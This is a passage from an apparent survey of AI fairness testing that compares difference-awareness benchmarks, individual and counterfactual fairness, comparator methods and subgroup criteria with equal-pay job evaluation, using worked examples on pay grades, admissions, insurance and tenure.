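N is the number of questions that call for a distinction, A is the number of those questions where the model picks the correct group, and F is the number of times it draws a distinction when it shouldn't. A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 on difference awareness. A model that always draws a distinction, and picks the correct group whenever there is one, scores 1 on difference awareness but 0.5 on contextual awareness.

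Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o did best on older fairness tests, scoring at least 0.95, but they seldom scored above 0.75 on the new benchmarks. More capable models were better at avoiding unwarranted distinctions but no better at recognizing warranted ones. Telling a model to be unbiased usually lowered its difference awareness. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might then answer that neither sex was.

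Four of the eight benchmarks are factual, so their answers are hard to dispute. The other four depend on values, such as whether employers should try harder to recruit an underrepresented group. Someone who rejects those values could reasonably think that a model with a low score behaved correctly. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the benchmarks that fit their purpose instead of averaging all eight.

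Bhargava and colleagues tested newer models on a related distinction. They asked which of two equally qualified candidates was likely to be chosen and which should be. Treating the candidates equally is a defensible answer to the second question, but it may be a false answer to the first if employers are known to discriminate. The researchers scored how much more often a model treated the candidates equally when asked who should be chosen than when asked who was likely to be. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged +0.52, so it mostly separated the two questions. GPT-5.5 averaged −0.14, or about zero when it was not told to pick one candidate. A test that asked only who should be chosen could not have revealed this difference.

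Job evaluation has no direct counterpart to asymmetric counterfactuals, because evaluators are supposed to rate a job without regard to the worker's sex.

### When groups bring different requests

Rickman excluded care records that mentioned domestic violence or a history of mastectomy because changing the pronouns would not have produced a comparable situation. This was sensible for measuring the effect of gender alone, but it means the test cannot show whether the models summarize those records well, and a model that handled them badly would harm women most.

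Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. People in different groups ask ChatGPT about different subjects and write in different styles, and changing the user's name does not capture these differences. Garg and colleagues state the problem formally. If two identity words appear in entirely separate kinds of text, a classifier can keep each text's score the same when the words are swapped and still be accurate only on the kind of text in which the first word appears.

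An identical-input test cannot detect that an AI system gives worse answers to questions asked mostly by women than to questions asked mostly by men, just as a same-job rule cannot detect that a council with segregated jobs underpays all its meal supervisors.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gives a good answer to 60% of questions about endometriosis, a disease of the tissue that lines the womb, and to 90% of questions about the prostate. Both rates stay the same whatever the user's name.

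| | Endometriosis questions | Prostate questions | Good answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions from women | 90 | 10 | 63% |
| 100 questions from men | 10 | 90 | 87% |

An identical-input test finds no gap on either subject, although men get good answers 24 percentage points more often. The overall gap can be split into two parts:

gap = Σ m(t) × [qₘ(t) − q_w(t)] + Σ [m(t) − w(t)] × q_w(t)

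For each subject t, m(t) and w(t) are the shares of men's and women's questions about t, and qₘ(t) and q_w(t) are the shares of those questions that the chatbot answers well. The first sum, which is 0 here, is the gap that remains when both groups ask the same questions. The second, which is 24 points, is the gap that arises because they ask different ones.

The same equation works for wages if t is a job and q is its pay. The first sum then covers unequal pay within a job, and the second covers the effect of women and men holding different jobs. Identical-input tests and same-job rules both cover only the first sum.

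A gap in the second sum is not automatically unfair. A librarian can earn less than someone with a more demanding job, and a chatbot may do worse on endometriosis because those questions are harder. The analogy is limited because greater demands justify higher pay for a worker but help to explain worse answers from a chatbot. In both settings, someone has to establish that the work or the questions are comparable before calling the gap a disparity.

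The available evidence on women's health does not show whether models do worse there than in the rest of medicine. *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a failure rate of about 60% across the models it covers, which is worrying in itself. Within women's health, the models generally did better on obstetrics, gynaecology and primary care than on cancer and emergency medicine.

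*WHBench* (2026), which covers 22 models and 47 scenarios in women's health, has a similar limitation. Clinicians wrote each scenario to target a known weakness, such as outdated guidelines or dosage errors, so heart disease scenarios written to be equally tricky might produce equally low scores. Graders agreed only modestly on individual verdicts, although they ranked the models in much the same order. The benchmark is therefore better suited to comparing models than to measuring a small gap between two areas of medicine.

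Researchers have controlled difficulty more successfully when studying how people write. Eloundou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, who added descriptions of different users to the same multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 was less accurate for users described as having weaker English or less education. Because the questions were the same, difficulty cannot explain the gap. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) tests dialect itself by inserting features of dialects such as Singapore English into prompts while trying to keep the requests equally difficult. The paper cautions that the results may not apply to text written by native speakers.

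These studies extend the identical-input test by treating a user's dialect or education as the marker. They can reveal when some users get worse answers to the same request, and those differences belong in the first sum. To measure the second sum, a tester would have to decide which questions about endometriosis are comparable to which questions about the prostate, and swapping names cannot show that.

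## Similarity metrics: when different cases count as alike

To compare a question about endometriosis with one about the prostate, a tester needs a rule for deciding how alike two cases are. Computer scientists call this rule a similarity metric. It gives the distance between two cases for a particular task, and a small distance means they are alike. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) uses such a metric to define individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly.

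### The fairness condition

Individual fairness limits how far apart two people's outputs may be:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ L · d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) is the distance between them. M is the AI system, and its output M(x) is the probability of each outcome for x, such as a 90% chance of admission and a 10% chance of rejection. D measures how much M(x) and M(y) differ. L is a constant that sets the largest difference in output allowed per unit of distance. Dwork and colleagues left out L, which is the same as setting it to 1, but later papers such as *FairExpand* (2025) include it.

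Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives an example from university admissions. Two applicants from the same school have similar grades and test scores, but one comes from a less wealthy family. The metric leaves out wealth and puts them 0.01 apart. If the system gives one applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the other 0.7, the 0.2 difference is 20 times the limit when L is 1. An identical-input test covers the special case where the distance is zero, so the outputs must match.

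A distance must also follow the usual rules, which de Raaij (2026) lists in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of Harvard lecture notes: the distance from a case to itself is zero, the distance between two cases is the same in both directions, and it is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third case. Deciding which features should count is much harder. Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to be public and open to revision, and expected that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization might propose it. A company could then use any system that satisfied the condition, including the most profitable one.

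The condition limits differences in output but never requires them, so a system that gives everyone the same output always passes. The limit is also the same whichever person gets more. Suppose L allows 10 euros a month for each point of job value, and a woman's job scores 560 points while a man's scores 500. The employer could then pay her up to 600 euros a month less than him, even though her job is worth more. Mary Murphy won her case against an employer that paid less for higher-value work. A fairness test based on equal pay law would therefore need a rule about who may get less, as well as a limit on the gap.

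### Point totals as distances

Job evaluation offers one way to measure the distance between different cases. If V(x) is a job's point total, the distance between two jobs could be the difference between their totals:

d(x, y) = |V(x) − V(y)|

This satisfies all of de Raaij's rules, and it can put two very different jobs at distance zero. In an illustrative plan with two equally weighted factors, knowledge and physical effort, a librarian's job has levels (4, 2) and a refuse collector's has levels (2, 4). Both jobs total 6, so the distance between them is 0. The ordinary straight-line distance is quite different:

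√((4 − 2)² + (2 − 4)²) = √8 ≈ 2.83

A library assistant whose job has levels (3, 2) would be at distance 1 from the librarian on both measures. The assistant is the librarian's closer comparator by straight-line distance, but the refuse collector is closer by point totals.

The choice of distance determines what the fairness condition requires. The council must pay the librarian and the refuse collector the same if it compares point totals, but their pay may differ by up to 2.83 times L if it uses straight-line distance. Straight-line distance is small only when two jobs are close on every factor, so it works much like the factor-by-factor comparison in the American Equal Pay Act.

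There are also options in between. Researchers often use a family of metrics called Mahalanobis distances, which can weight features differently and let one offset another. For two equally weighted factors, the formula is:

d(x, y) = √(a² + b² + 2c·a·b)

Here a and b are the differences between the two jobs on each factor, and c, between 0 and 1, sets how far a strength on one factor makes up for a weakness on the other. When c is 0, the librarian and the refuse collector are 2.83 apart, as before. When c is 0.5, they are 2 apart. When c is 1, the formula gives the difference in point totals, which is 0 for these two jobs. A tester can therefore allow partial offsetting, which neither equal pay standard does explicitly.

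### What happens at a grade boundary

Most employers that score jobs pay by grade instead of by exact points, and this breaks the fairness condition. Suppose one grade covers 601 to 650 points and pays 3,000 euros a month, and the next covers 651 to 700 and pays 3,600. Jobs with 649 and 651 points are almost identical in value but 600 euros a month apart in pay, while jobs with 601 and 649 points get the same pay.

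L would have to be at least 300 euros per point to allow the gap at the boundary. But a value that high would also allow a gap of 14,400 euros between the jobs with 601 and 649 points, so the condition would no longer rule out much.

The problem also arises outside pay. Fleisher cites an earlier argument by Benjamin Johnson and Richard Jordan that the maxim "treat like cases alike" rules out sharp cutoffs such as a minimum driving age. In *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, Johnson and Jordan (2025) conclude that the maxim has real content but determines the outcome of far more cases than most people would want. This can happen through a chain of small steps. If jobs within two points of each other must get the same pay, then a job with 601 points must match one with 603, which must match one with 605, and eventually every job in the company pays the same.

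The employer could abolish grades and pay 12 euros a month for each point. The jobs with 649 and 651 points would then differ by only 24 euros. But committees don't score jobs that precisely, and even the negligible gap between the sous chef and the event coordinator at Saveur Européenne would become a pay difference of about 58 euros. With grades, a small scoring error doesn't affect pay unless the job is near the edge of a band, where the error can make a large difference.

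Because the condition applies to probabilities, a lottery would also satisfy it. A job's chance of the higher grade could rise steadily from 0% at 625 points to 100% at 675, so the two jobs near the boundary would have chances of 48% and 52%. But after the draw, the pay for two jobs with the same score could differ by 600 euros, which few workers would accept.

Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, argue that rules for every pair of people may be too strict and may not identify who is treated inconsistently. They compare each person's output with a weighted average of similar people's outputs. In the pay example, a job with 651 points would pay about 300 euros more than the average of its neighbours on both sides of the boundary, while a job with 625 points would match its neighbours. This comparison would show the employer which jobs the jump in pay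 affects, but it would not remove the jump.

### Asking people who is similar

Dwork and colleagues did not supply a metric, so later researchers have tried to build one from people's judgements. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) relies on a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field well and has no explicit biases. The arbiter answers triplet questions, such as whether person a is more like b or c, and occasionally gives a distance as a number.

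People find it hard to give consistent numbers, so Ilvento's method asks for few of them. The method starts from one reference person, r, and uses triplet questions to sort everyone else by distance from r. The arbiter then gives numerical distances at a few points in that order. For any other two people, the estimated distance is:

dᵣ(x, y) = |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|

This has the same form as the difference between two point totals, with distance from r in place of V. It can put very different people at distance zero if they are equally far from r in different directions. Ilvento treats this as lost information and adds more reference people to recover some of it. Job evaluators, by contrast, may want a librarian and a refuse collector to be at distance zero.

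Ilvento's main results assume a single arbiter, or several who always agree. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2019) found that real people agree much less. In the study, 20 Americans who said they had served on a jury saw the records of 200 defendants, rated each defendant's likelihood of reoffending on a five-point scale, and said whether they would grant bail. On average, the jurors would have granted bail to 18.9% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but individual jurors' rates ranged from 0% to 76.5%.

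The researchers used the ratings to learn metrics that place similarly rated defendants close together. On defendants left out of the training, these metrics reproduced the jurors' relative judgements much better than straight-line distance did, but predicted the ratings themselves only slightly better. The metrics probably do not capture a standard of fairness. Jurors earned a bonus for each bail decision that matched whether the defendant later reoffended, so the bonus rewarded accurate prediction. Two defendants can also get the same rating for different reasons, so the rating is a kind of total score whose weights the jurors never stated.

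Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use only triplet questions and allow for mistakes. They assume that experts make more mistakes when the two distances are close:

P(expert says i is closer to j than to k) = 1 / (1 + exp(d(i, j)² − d(i, k)²))

If j and k are equally far from i, the expert chooses each half the time. If k's squared distance is greater by 2, the expert chooses j 88% of the time. The algorithm roughly estimates the distances from the answers, then adjusts a Mahalanobis metric step by step to make those answers as likely as possible. In principle, the resulting metric could show that experts compare total scores, because the difference between point totals is one kind of Mahalanobis metric.

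In tests on artificial data and on employment, credit card and diabetes records, systems trained to be fair under the learned metric were equally fair under the true one to within 1%. But the researchers invented the true metric and simulated the experts' answers, so the tests show that the algorithm can recover a metric, not that real experts have one. The tests also used about half of all possible triplets, or hundreds of thousands of answers for 120 people. By contrast, the committee at Saveur Européenne could evaluate all its jobs with 294 ratings, by agreeing on 14 levels for each of 21 jobs.

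A committee also records its reasons, so workers can challenge a rating. Ilvento's arbiter does not have to give reasons, because the method assumes that people can recognize fairness without being able to describe it. The arbiter's judgments may capture considerations that a factor plan would miss, but only if the data include them.

Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, ask people which individuals are equally deserving, or have them sort individuals into classes much like job grades, instead of asking for distances between individuals. When people cannot compare members of different groups, the method ranks each group separately and matches equal ranks. For example, a machine learning researcher in the top 10% of that field counts as similar to a programming language researcher in the top 10% of theirs. A council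 that did this with jobs would match the most demanding library job with the most demanding job in refuse collection without checking whether the two were equally demanding, which is what job evaluation is supposed to find out.

In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) asks people which defendants are "similarly situated" and, separately, how large a gap between their scores is acceptable. Different communities may give different answers, and satisfying all of them can require large changes. In one of Shah's examples, a system gives four people scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One standard allows a gap of at most 1/6 between the first and second people and between the third and fourth. Another sets the same limit for the second and third. The system can satisfy either standard by moving scores by no more than 1/12, but to satisfy both it has to move some by 1/4. A works committee avoids these larger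 changes by agreeing on one factor plan, which requires some members to make concessions.

### Fleisher's objections

Fleisher considers individual fairness a useful tool but gives four reasons against using it as the definition of fairness. All four apply to job evaluation to some degree.

Similar treatment can still be unfair. A system that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, but capable applicants can rightly complain. Job evaluation has the same weakness when a company underpays everyone. It offers slightly more protection because employers should close a pay gap by raising the lower pay, whereas a system can satisfy individual fairness by making the better-treated people worse off.

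Fleisher also warns that human arbiters may share biases, a problem that job evaluation committees also face. Sahlgren and Laitinen reply that more arbiters, from more varied backgrounds, may have different biases. This is reasonable for biases that vary, but both men and women tend to value work less when women do it. Fleisher's remedy is to also check the results against group statistics, which does not depend on the arbiters' biases cancelling out.

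The objection about circularity is harder to answer. Nobody can apply individual fairness without first deciding which differences between people matter, and that is already a judgement about fairness. Fleisher compares two universities. At one, a system learns from past decisions to prefer white applicants, and this predicts success accurately because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores because the test may be biased and they have had less access to preparation. Each university could satisfy individual fairness under a metric that treats race as relevant, so only a prior moral judgement can distinguish the two.

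Handing that judgement to an algorithm doesn't help. In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva (2024) considers using machine learning to find the features that best predict the outcome and basing the metric on those. Someone would then have to check that this second algorithm was fair, which would require another metric under the same definition of fairness. Equally accurate models may also rely on different features and so produce different metrics, with no principled way to choose between them.

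Job evaluation is less exposed to this objection because lawmakers have already made some of the judgements by naming the four factors. But employers still have to choose subfactors and weights, so job evaluation cannot define fair pay without an earlier judgement about what deserves pay. It can still work as a procedure, since employers and workers can argue about the factors before anyone scores a job. Someone testing a lending model or a chatbot would have to make these judgements from scratch, because the four factors describe jobs.

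### Values with no common scale

Fleisher's last objection is that some values cannot be combined into a single number. In Fleisher's example, an admissions committee cannot decide between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Their grades and test scores are the same. Claire then retakes the test and gains 20 points, which makes her a slightly stronger candidate, but the committee still cannot decide between the two.

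Suppose Alice is the ideal applicant, so that a shorter distance from Alice means a better application. If the committee's indecision means that two candidates are equally good, three things must be true:

d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, Claire)

d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, Claire with 20 more points)

d(Alice, Claire with 20 more points) < d(Alice, Claire)

No set of numbers satisfies all three, so Fleisher concludes that no metric can represent the committee's values. The same could happen with jobs. Evaluators who cannot say whether a librarian's or a refuse collector's job is worth more may still be unable to say if the bins get slightly heavier. A points scale, however, always produces an answer, because one more level of physical effort raises the refuse collector's total.

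The argument assumes that indecision means exact equality, but a committee might instead treat small differences between very unlike candidates as too close to call, which Ilvento permits in a relaxed version of the method. Bridget could be 0.200 from Alice, Claire 0.205, and Claire with the extra points 0.203. The committee can easily see that Claire has improved, because nothing else about her has changed, but it cannot reliably detect a difference of 0.003 between her and Bridget. These numbers are consistent, but they may be more precise than the values behind them, so a tester who uses such a metric should not rely on small differences between unlike cases.

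Sahlgren and Laitinen describe three views of such cases, using the example of a technology company that wants to hire an ethicist. Two of the candidates, Alex and Bill, are philosophers, and the third, Connie, is a computer scientist with industry experience. A ranking system puts Alex slightly ahead of Bill, perhaps because Alex has published one more paper.

| View | How candidates compare | What a ranking should look like |
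|---|---|---|
| Eliminativism | One is always better, or they are exactly equal, even if people cannot tell | An exact order can be correct |
| Parity | Alex and Connie can be "on a par": neither is better, and they are not equal | Some pairs have no order |
| Clumpiness | Value comes in clumps, and everyone in a clump is exactly equal | Small differences in score within a clump do not count |

The choice between these views can have legal consequences. Finnish law lets an employer favour a candidate from an underrepresented group over others with "roughly the same qualifications". If value is clumpy, that phrase could mean candidates in the same clump. If parity exists, it could cover Alex and Connie even though they are not equal on any scale.

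Job grades fit the clumpy view, because all the jobs in a grade count as equal. Grades would resolve the puzzle about Bridget and Claire by putting all three applications in one band. But this would also make Claire's improved application equal to her earlier one, which Fleisher considers a distortion. The clumpy view also leaves the boundary problem unsolved, because someone still has to decide where one clump ends. Sahlgren and Laitinen ask whether "roughly the same" might extend to the clump below. An employer could similarly review any two jobs that fall just on either side of a boundary.

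### Comparing groups instead of individuals

Eva thinks the problem of choosing a similarity metric has no good solution and proposes comparing groups instead. The proposal, called base rate tracking, uses the base rate, which is the share of a group that actually has the outcome the system predicts:

average score of group 1 − average score of group 2 = base rate of group 1 − base rate of group 2

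If 30% of one group and 20% of another default on their loans, the groups' average predicted risks should also differ by 10 percentage points. The tester doesn't have to judge which individuals are alike. Like individual fairness, this rule prevents a system from exaggerating a difference, but it also prevents understating one.

Averages can hide unfairness to individuals. If a lender swaps the risk scores of a well-qualified woman and a poorly qualified one, the average score for women stays the same. Eva accepts that base rate tracking misses this and recommends using it with other group criteria, such as equal error rates, which would detect the problem if the lender swapped many scores. However, Eva cites a proof that base rate tracking is incompatible with equalized odds except in trivial cases. Base rates can also reflect past discrimination. Eva suggests that decision-makers could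 correct for this when they act on the scores.

Base rate tracking works better for loans than for pay, because nobody can observe a job's true value. To apply it to pay, an employer would have to compare the gap in average pay between women and men with the gap in the average value of their jobs. The employer would still need point totals to measure that value, and would therefore still rely on all the judgements behind them. Errors could also cancel out. A council could underpay 40 female meal supervisors by 2 pounds an hour and overpay 40 female librarians by the same amount, and women's average pay would still be right.

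## Counterfactual and subgroup criteria: which differences to hold fixed

Similarity metrics measure how alike two real cases are. Some researchers instead compare a person with the person they would have been in another group. Others compare groups, but only among people who share some relevant feature. With either approach, the tester has to decide which differences to hold fixed and which to let vary.

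### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. To work out what would have happened, the tester needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each feature of a person depends on the others. The condition is:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

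A is the protected attribute, such as race or sex. The person's actual group is a, and a′ is another group. X is the rest of the person's record, and Ŷ is the system's prediction. U is the set of background facts about the person that do not depend on group. The subscript A←a′ means the tester changes the group in the model and lets that change affect everything that depends on it. Both sides of the equation start from the same person's actual record and must match for every possible prediction y.

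In one of the paper's examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so a car insurer that charges extra for red cars overcharges them.

Suppose a score for how red a driver's car is, X, equals U + 2A. The background variable U is the driver's aggression, and A is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. One member of the group has X = 5. The tester first infers U from the driver's record, a step called abduction, and gets U = 5 − 2 = 3. The next step, action, changes the driver's group by setting A to 0. The last step, prediction, recalculates everything that depends on group, so X becomes 3.

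If the insurer charges 100 pounds for each point of X, this driver pays 500 pounds but would have paid 300 outside the group. If it charges 100 pounds for each point of U, the driver pays 300 either way. But the insurer can only work out U from X if it knows the driver's race, so in this case ignoring race makes the prices unfair.

### Why this is not an identical-input test

Counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues define it, holds constant only the things that do not causally depend on the protected attribute. In their example, the colour of a person's car does depend on it, so the colour changes too. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes the counterfactual world as one where only the protected attribute has changed, "everything else remaining equal", which wrongly makes counterfactual fairness sound like an identical-input test.

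The two tests can give opposite results for the same driver:

| Insurer's price | Identical-input test: change the group, keep X at 5 | Counterfactual test: change the group, X falls to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pounds per point of X | 500 and 500: pass | 500 and 300: fail |
| 100 pounds per point of U, calculated as X − 2A | 300 and 500: fail | 300 and 300: pass |

The second insurer fails the identical-input test because two people from different groups with equally red cars count as alike under the test, even though they are not equally aggressive in the causal model.

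A tester can run an identical-input test without knowing the causes of a person's record. Counterfactual fairness depends on a model of those causes, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same data. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) gives an example of two causal models that produce identical data but lead to different judgements about fairness. If the assumed model is wrong, a system that passes the test may be unfair in use. Kilbertus developed tools to measure how unfair it could be if an unmeasured cause affected several features at once.

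The surest way to satisfy the condition is to use only information that group membership does not affect, but little such information may exist. Kusner and colleagues tried to predict first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They believed that race and sex affected students' earlier grades and entrance test scores, so they could not safely use those grades or scores directly. Instead, they estimated each student's knowledge, a hidden variable they assumed was independent of race and sex, and based the prediction on that estimate.

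The typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used every variable, including race and sex. A version with stronger assumptions reduced the error to 0.918. The loss of accuracy is small but hard to interpret, because the researchers believed the first-year grades they were predicting were biased too.

### Clara, Mike and Vincent

*Mutatis Mutandis* (Álvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) uses the same causal reasoning to choose comparators. In its example, a university decides whether to give researchers tenure, a permanent post, by counting their publications. The university turns down both Clara and Mike, who have 12 papers each, so comparing her with him gives no sign of discrimination.

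But Clara is a mother, and research suggests that parenthood reduces women's academic output more than men's. If it cost her six papers, a better comparator might be Vincent, who has 18 papers and got tenure. Álvarez and Ruggieri call Mike a *ceteris paribus* ("all else equal") comparator and Vincent a *mutatis mutandis* ("with the appropriate adjustments") comparator. The two definitions differ in only one term:

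standard comparator: d(x, x′) ≤ ε

adjusted comparator: d(x̃, x′) ≤ ε

Here x is Clara's record, x′ is the comparator's, and ε is the greatest distance at which two records count as similar. The adjusted record, x̃, is an estimate of what Clara's record would have been without the effects of group membership. Álvarez and Ruggieri want testers to be able to choose between the two comparators, and do not claim that the adjusted one is always better.

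They tested the standard and adjusted methods on the law school data. An imaginary school admitted applicants, without using race or sex, if 0.6 times their undergraduate grade average plus 0.4 times their entrance test score exceeded 20.8. For each applicant from a protected group, the standard method found the k most similar applicants in the same group and the k most similar outside it. If the first set had a higher rejection rate than the second, the method counted the applicant as a possible victim of discrimination. The adjusted method differed only in choosing the second set by similarity to the applicant's adjusted record.

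| Size of each set (k) | Race: standard | Race: adjusted | Sex: standard | Sex: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 296 | 117 | 106 |
| 50 | 61 | 337 | 229 | 253 |
| 100 | 64 | 400 | 258 | 296 |
| 200 | 75 | 476 | 368 | 449 |
| 500 | 108 | 605 | 492 | 605 |

The adjustment makes a large difference for race and a small one for sex. In the causal model, being non-white lowers an applicant's test score by 4.64 points and grade average by 0.22. Removing both effects adds about 2 points to the total that the school compares with its cutoff. Being female lowers the test score by only 0.61 points and raises the grade average by 0.13, so the adjustment adds less than 0.2 points to the total.

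These counts are not reliable estimates of discrimination. The imaginary school treats applicants with the same scores identically, so the standard method would have found no cases if every match had been exact. Its 61 race cases at k = 50 must come from small differences between the applicants it matched. The adjusted method has the same problem, and it also assumes that race caused the entire average gap in scores. If some of the gap has causes unrelated to race, the method will flag too many people.

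### Kohler-Hausmann's objection

All of these tests require the tester to imagine the same person with a different race or sex. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that for race this is a conceptual mistake. The title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up to see how New Yorkers treat a white man. The make-up changes a sign of race, but Kohler-Hausmann argues that race is more than its signs. Slavery, segregation, immigration law and unequal access to jobs created the racial categories Americans use, so a tester cannot change someone's race while leaving the rest of the person as they were.

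*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a résumé. Suppose a tester changes an applicant from Black to white but keeps the name Jamal and a degree from Howard, a historically Black university. An employer would read both details differently on a white applicant's résumé, so the tester has changed more than race.

Kohler-Hausmann concludes that measuring an "effect of race" cannot establish discrimination without explaining what the racial category consists of and what fair treatment would require in that setting. Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend the argument to sex in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). Many social scientists avoid the problem by measuring the effect of perceived race, such as how an employer reacts to a name. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question whether this effect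 is the same as racial discrimination, as researchers commonly assume.

Álvarez and Ruggieri accept Kohler-Hausmann's point that the standard comparator wrongly assumes a Black applicant would have had the same record if white. They respond with the adjusted comparator, which lets the record change. But they see no better framework for testing discrimination than counterfactual reasoning, and they complain that Kohler-Hausmann offers no alternative method.

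Their reply addresses the complaint that testers ignore how race shapes the rest of a person's life, but not the conceptual objection. To adjust a test score for race, the model must treat race as a cause and the applicant's schooling as a separate effect. If segregated schooling is part of what race is in America, there is no clear way to separate the two.

Mossé and colleagues offer a better answer. They describe a bird trained to peck at red objects. When it pecks at a crimson one, both "because it is red" and "because it is crimson" are correct explanations, though changing the object from red to blue would also change its shade. In their model, race is likewise a high-level description of many lower-level features, so changing race always means changing some of those features. The tester has to list them, and different lists can lead to different conclusions about whether discrimination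 occurred.

This makes it coherent to say that race causes worse treatment, but it does not settle which features belong on the list. Mossé and colleagues accept that the choice is partly a value judgement. An explicit list, like a factor plan in job evaluation, at least lets people dispute specific items.

### Adjusting a record or revaluing the work

Using Vincent as an adjusted comparator corrects Clara's record for the effects of group membership. Job evaluation instead corrects the value that an employer puts on different kinds of work, so Vincent is not an equal-value comparator, even though his record differs from Clara's and the two count as alike.

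If Vincent is the comparator, the university still measures merit in papers and credits Clara with the papers she would have written. An equal-value approach would count the work she actually did. If she spent her time supervising doctoral students, and that was as demanding as writing six papers, her record would be worth as much as Vincent's. A man who did the same supervision would also benefit, though he would gain nothing from an adjustment for motherhood.

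The two approaches can also lead to opposite results. Suppose a causal model predicts that one of the council's meal supervisors would have become an engineer if she had been a man. Counterfactual fairness would then require the council to pay her as much as an engineer, even if the engineer's job scored twice as many points. Equal pay law would reject that comparison. If the model instead predicts that she would have been a meal supervisor either way, she would have earned the same 12 pounds an hour as a man, so her pay would be counterfactually fair, even though park supervisors earn 3 pounds more for work of equal value.

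Sex can affect pay by influencing which job a person does or what employers pay for that job. The equal-value rule forbids only the second effect, while counterfactual fairness forbids both for the individual. However, counterfactual fairness cannot detect the second effect when everyone in a job gets the same low rate.

Researchers can limit counterfactual fairness to particular causal paths. This "path-specific" method removes some effects of race and keeps those that travel along paths "deemed 'fair'" (Phenomenal World, 2019). A tester could in principle allow sex to affect pay only through the demands of the job, but would still need job evaluation to measure those demands.

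### Overlapping subgroups

Group statistics need no causal model, but a system can look fair to every group the tester checks and still be unfair to some of the people in those groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A system accepts these shares of each:

| | Men | Women | All |
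|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A tester who looked at race and sex separately would find no gap, although the system rejects every Black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party. Their remedy, subgroup fairness, applies one condition to every group g in a large family of overlapping groups:

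α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ

α(g) is the group's share of the population, β(g) is the difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, and γ is the largest product the tester will allow. For Black women, α is 0.25 and β is 0.5, so the product is 0.125. The system fails if γ is any lower than that.

Multiplying by the group's size gives small groups little protection. If a system rejects everyone in a group that makes up 1% of the population, and accepts half of people overall, the product is 0.005, so the system would pass with γ set at 0.01. The weighting has a statistical reason, since a gap in a very small group may be due to chance. But equal pay law makes no such allowance. Julie Hayward's claim as a cook did not depend on how many other cooks the shipyard employed.

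The tester also cannot demand fairness for every possible group, because any system that makes mistakes is "unfair" to the group consisting of exactly the people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a fairly simple rule can define from protected attributes. This can still leave many groups, since ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations.

Instead of checking subgroups one by one, the tester can train a second model to predict the system's decisions from protected attributes alone. If the second model is accurate enough, the people it predicts will be rejected, or those it predicts will be accepted, form a group that the system treats differently. Kearns and colleagues prove that no fast method can find such groups in every case, given standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers. But ordinary learning algorithms often succeed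 on real data. In one experiment, the researchers trained a system on crime data while a second algorithm repeatedly searched for the worst-treated group. The resulting system had roughly equal false positive rates across groups that simple rules could define from 18 protected attributes.

According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), standard methods of making a system fairer often removed the gaps for individual attributes in experiments from 2019 but left substantial gaps for combinations of attributes.

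Subgroup fairness would help an employee who faces discrimination as a Black woman, because comparisons by race alone or sex alone could miss that discrimination. It would not help the meal supervisors in the same way, because Kearns and colleagues define groups by who people are, not by the work they do.

### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) allows any feature in the data to define a group. Its accuracy criterion is calibration. A system is calibrated for a group if, for example, about 30% of the members it gives a 30% chance of repaying a loan do repay.

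Calibration is a weak protection on its own. Suppose a poor community has 20 people with a 90% chance of repaying and 80 people with a 15% chance, for an average of 30%. A lender that scores everyone in the community at 30% and rejects them all is perfectly calibrated for that community, but the 20 good borrowers do not get loans.

Multicalibration requires accurate scores for every group S in a large family:

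|v − average of pᵢ over members of S with score v| ≤ α

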